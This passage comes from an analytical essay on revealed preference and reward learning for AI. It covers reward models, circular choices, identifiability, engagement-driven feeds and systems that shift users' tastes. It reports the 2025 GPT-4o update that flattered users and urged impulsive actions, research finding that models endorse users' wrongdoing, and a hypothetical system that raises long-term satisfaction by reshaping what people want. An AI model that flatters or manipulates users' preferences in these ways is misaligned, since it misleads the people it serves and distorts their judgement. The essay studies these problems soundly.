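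Thoma would describe the two answers as the raters saw them. On that description, the raters chose an answer they believed was correct, so their choice doesn't have to mean that they like wrong doses. But the reward model scores the text itself, and the developer can't apply Thoma's description without finding out which raters noticed the error.

People are badly placed to notice that praise is undeserved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI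 believed that this signal, together with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it on the strength of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

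Experiments suggest that the users' reaction was not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. When members of an internet forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51 per cent of cases.

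The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person whom the forum had blamed. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some got replies that endorsed their actions, and others got disapproving ones. Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it. After the live chats, those who had received endorsement rated themselves 25 per cent higher on being in the right, and 10 per cent lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. Many participants called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". They apparently valued the replies because they mistook them for an impartial opinion, which fits Hausman's objection well.

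The experiments are weaker evidence about choice than about ratings. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody picked flattery over criticism. Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral reply because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval, so we can't tell how much participants liked endorsement and how much they disliked criticism. The participants in the live chats described conflicts that no forum had judged, so some may have been right to feel surer of themselves.

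OpenAI's main remedy was to give people other than users more authority. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and let testers' concerns block a release even when users' reactions looked good. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to be able to require similar audits. A defender of the choice standard will reply that a tester who finds a model "off" is going by his own taste, and that a lonely user may know she is being flattered and want it anyway.

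That reply has some force in the flattery case but little in the medicine case. A pharmacist who points out the wrong dose tells the raters something they would want to know, much like the bystander who pulls Bernheim's tourist out of the road. The developer can show the raters the correction and let them choose again. A defender could accept this, because the developer relies on the pharmacist for a fact and on the raters for the choice. The missing fact is harder to supply in the flattery case, because somebody has to decide whether the user deserved the praise.

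### One score for several reasons

Sen's polite guest takes an apple when there are two and refuses when there is only one. A reward model has no room for this. When people choose from more than two answers, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model makes the chance of choosing an answer proportional to e^r, where r is its score. The odds between answers x and y are then

P(x) / P(y) = e^(r(x) − r(y)),

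whatever else is on offer. Suppose people split evenly between a long recipe and a short one, and the developer adds a copy of the long recipe with one word changed. The model predicts that each will get a third of the choices. But people who wanted a short recipe still want one, so we would expect it to keep its half while the two long ones share the rest.

Raters can also learn something from a new answer, as Ruth learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine. If a third answer warns that the dose in the first is dangerous, raters who used to choose the first over the second will switch. No single pair of scores for the first two answers fits the raters' choices both with and without the third.

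Developers avoid these cases by showing raters two answers at a time, but pairs can also cause problems. Raters' choices can be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such circles to different features deciding different comparisons. One response, proposed by Munos and colleagues, is to drop the single score and look for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. If people made each of the three choices above 80 per cent of the time, a system trained this way would give each answer a third of the time. This is faithful to the recorded choices, but it gives little reason to think that anyone knows which answer is good for the user.

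Pairwise comparisons can also hide how raters differ. Suppose half of them always rank three answers A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everybody answered at random. Asking raters to rank all three would reveal the difference, because these two groups would never put B first, while raters answering at random would put it first a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that, when raters differ, pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences among them.

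Sen's complaint that one ranking is used to represent too many things applies even to a rater who never contradicts herself. Suppose Meera compares two replies to a man who wants to quit his job. She finds the first funnier and the second more honest, and her instructions tell her to favour caution. She chooses the second. The record doesn't show whether she chose it because she valued its honesty, was following her instructions or disliked the joke in the first.

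*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a general critique of what it terms *preferentist* views: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational agents maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or an overall judgement in its favour. Raters usually provide something narrower, which they call a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a reply follows the user's instructions. A model fitted to such judgements may be a reasonable guide to following instructions, but it isn't a guide to what is good for the user as a whole, and they expect it to generalize poorly to other settings.

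Critics also doubt that people can always rank their options. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom might be unable to rank the two. If such people split evenly between the options, a reward model trained on their choices scores the options as equally good, though they may be unranked, like Ruth's pension and her full salary.

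Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept training AI on preferences for tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade one consideration against another. They want a general assistant to be trained instead to meet the standards that go with its role, and they want everyone affected to negotiate those standards.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most did not define values and used preferences in their place. They trace this substitution to revealed preference theory. The substitution is probably less common in the field than in their sample, because they drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have human feedback or human preferences in the title.

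In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that when someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. They argue that the usual fixes, such as counting only informed preferences or excluding choices made under addiction, all rely on a judgement from outside the preferences about what counts as full information or as addiction. They propose "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from fads, compulsions and passing tastes.

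A defender can accept all of that criticism and apply it to the proposal, since somebody has to decide which of Ruth's wishes are values and which are fads. Edelman and colleagues answer that their approach limits what can count as a value without favouring particular values, as grammar limits what can count as a sentence. The comparison is too generous, because a rule that excludes a wish as a fad affects what Ruth gets. They give a better answer in a footnote, where they point out that nobody can ask people about every pair of options, so a developer who chooses which pairs to show already relies on some view of what matters. Developers who train AI on choices therefore still have to make judgements that Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to avoid, though they may have fewer to make.

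Summarizing people's reasons involves choosing which parts of them count, even though asking for reasons seems to respect people more than classifying their wishes does. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a language model combines people's justifications for their preferences into a single principle. Its instructions are to capture the general idea and not to highlight details of context. Suppose Meera marked down a joke because the user's father had just died. A summary that leaves out the death might read "avoid jokes", which she doesn't believe.

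*Position* (2026) is more open about overruling people. It proposes non-negotiable minimum standards and accepts that these would exclude a vast range of people's preferences. It rejects even the negotiated standards of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because people with bad values could write those values into them. A defender of choice would see this as the "social activism" that Gul and Pesendorfer complained about.

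Developers already train AI on written principles as well as choices. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to flatter users or encourage reliance that a user wouldn't endorse on reflection. A defender of revealed preference will point out that users usually haven't reflected, so somebody must guess what they would endorse.

The objection about deciding for the user is stronger against some principles than others. A rule that an assistant must not state a false dose, or praise work it has assessed as poor, restricts only the assistant. Users can still ignore its advice, just as clients can ignore an accountant whose professional rules they didn't help write. But a rule that makes the assistant refuse a request because the user's preference falls below a minimum standard set by someone else restricts what the user can get, so it needs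 further justification.

### Feeds that users regret

Even a system that learns directly from users' choices, without raters, may learn from the wrong ones. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one that looks ahead, and a platform that is designed to help her but has data only on what she does. They show that getting her to use the platform more can make her better or worse off, depending on how the platform changes its content.

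A simplified example shows why. Suppose that Ruth, thinking calmly, values a useful video at 3 and a tempting clip at 0. Watching either takes time she could have spent on something else worth 1 to her. She stops when the useful videos run out, unless there is another clip she can't resist.

| Feed | Useful videos | Tempting clips | Videos watched | Worth to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
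| More useful videos | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| Clips added | 4 | 16 | 20 | 12 − 20 = −8 |

Both changes increase her viewing, but the clips increase it far more, so a platform that judges by viewing will add them. She would then have been better off not opening the app, but the number of videos she watches does not distinguish this feed from a wonderful one.

Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in their 2025 audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected, largely by predicting what users would click, like or share, with the newest tweets from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm's selection contained more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said the political tweets it selected made them feel worse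 about the other side, and they did not prefer those tweets to the ones in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence that engagement mismeasures users' preferences about political tweets than about what they read in general.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but may also have shown users more tweets from their own side. A defender of revealed preference can object that the researchers wrote the question, and that people who say they dislike angry tweets may be giving the respectable answer. Someone also has to decide whether less anger justifies hearing less from opponents.

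The platform could learn from the limits Ruth sets in the morning, as Gul and Pesendorfer's model suggests, and it would be relying only on her choices. If she blocks the clips, the platform learns something it could not tell from her twenty videos. But it has to decide which feed she gets if she sets no limit, and that default is itself a frame. It still needs a reason to put her morning choice above her evening one.

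### Explanations that behaviour can't separate

A platform that sees Ruth watch sixteen clips can suppose that she enjoys them or that she can't stop. Economists call this a problem of *identification*, which Rawat describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Standard models in AI avoid it by assuming that people choose well apart from some random error. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

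e^(βU(c)),

where U(c) is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

The data fix only the product βU, which is why Tom's and Ruth's utility gaps couldn't show who cared more about the length of an answer. Because (−β)(−U) = βU, the same choices also fit a person with a negative β and the opposite utilities, who tends to choose whatever is worst for her. Developers rule her out by assuming that β is positive, but choices can't show whether that assumption is true.

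In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general result. They divide an account of behaviour into a *reward*, what the person wants, and a *planner*, the process that turns her wants into actions. Suppose Ruth takes the pasty every time the kiosk has one. She may like pasties best and choose well, like them least and always choose what she likes least, or want nothing in particular and have a habit of taking pasties. All three accounts fit everything she does, and would still fit if someone recorded every choice she could ever make.

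Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help to choose between these accounts. The reversed account is hardly longer than the sensible one, because it only changes "best" to "least" in two places. The habit account is never much longer than any other either, because a computer program that works out what Ruth will do from her wants and her way of choosing needs only a few extra lines to label its whole output a habit. The true account could easily be longer than either, because it has to include all the ways Ruth really makes mistakes.

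Gul and Pesendorfer would say that accounts with the same implications for choice have the same content. That is reasonable for an economist predicting pasty sales. But an assistant that buys Ruth's lunch needs to know what she wants. It would buy a pasty if it assumed she chooses what she likes most, and something else if it assumed she chooses what she likes least. If it made the second assumption and she sent back the salad it bought, it would take her complaint as another case of her choosing what she likes least.

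Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone has to add assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. A system would then treat some mistakes as the result of haste and give more weight to choices people thought about for longer. A defender can object that this too is a judgement about which of Ruth's choices should count, and that she may need only a second to pick the right lunch. But the defender's own rule, that whatever she chooses is better for her, is also an assumption of this kind and amounts to accepting the first account for every choice.

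Nobody seriously believes that Ruth hates pasties, so the extreme cases matter less than the theorem might suggest. The harder cases are those like the clips, where two ordinary explanations are both believable and common sense doesn't settle which assumption to add.

### When a system changes what people want

So far Ruth's preferences have stayed the same while a system learned them. In practice they change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix their target when developers collect the data. A system trained on last year's choices keeps serving last year's preferences unless someone retrains it.

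A system that keeps learning has a different problem, because it can influence the preferences it learns from. Suppose Ruth would give a weekly nature programme a score of 5 however often she saw it. She would give a quarrelsome talk show 2 the first time, but each viewing would raise her score by 1, up to a limit of 9. A system that maximizes her score one week at a time shows her the nature programme. A system that maximizes her total score over ten weeks shows her the talk show every time, because it would total 62 points and the nature programme 50, and by the end she would choose the talk show herself.

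She always understands what she is watching, and she scores each programme honestly. If we replace the talk show with opera, the numbers can stay the same, and many people would say that the system had educated her taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that we can't tell from satisfied expressed preferences whether a system respects people's agency or gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

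This complicates one remedy for flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce praise that users enjoy today and regret next month. But a system trained to raise satisfaction over many months could also succeed by changing what satisfies people, as the talk show does over ten weeks.

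Developers could try to serve the preferences Ruth would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when her preferences change because she has learned something. They think it fails when her preferences drift, or when she adapts to an addictive or oppressive environment, because her new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Counting her preferences at every date does not help much either. Ruth prefers the nature programme for the first three weeks, is indifferent in the fourth and prefers the talk show for the remaining six. The talk show wins the count only because the system created that preference early and it lasted.

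Drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence would solve the problem, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to do this. A defender of choice will add that whoever draws the line decides what Ruth is allowed to come to like, and that schools, friends and newspapers have always changed people's tastes without anyone's permission.

The defender can instead propose asking Ruth at the start whether she wants to acquire the taste. This is a choice between futures, much like her choice between restaurants in the morning, and her answer would often distinguish opera from the talk show. Asking works less well when she can't imagine what the new taste would be like. If the developer waits until she can, she will already have the taste and will probably approve of it.
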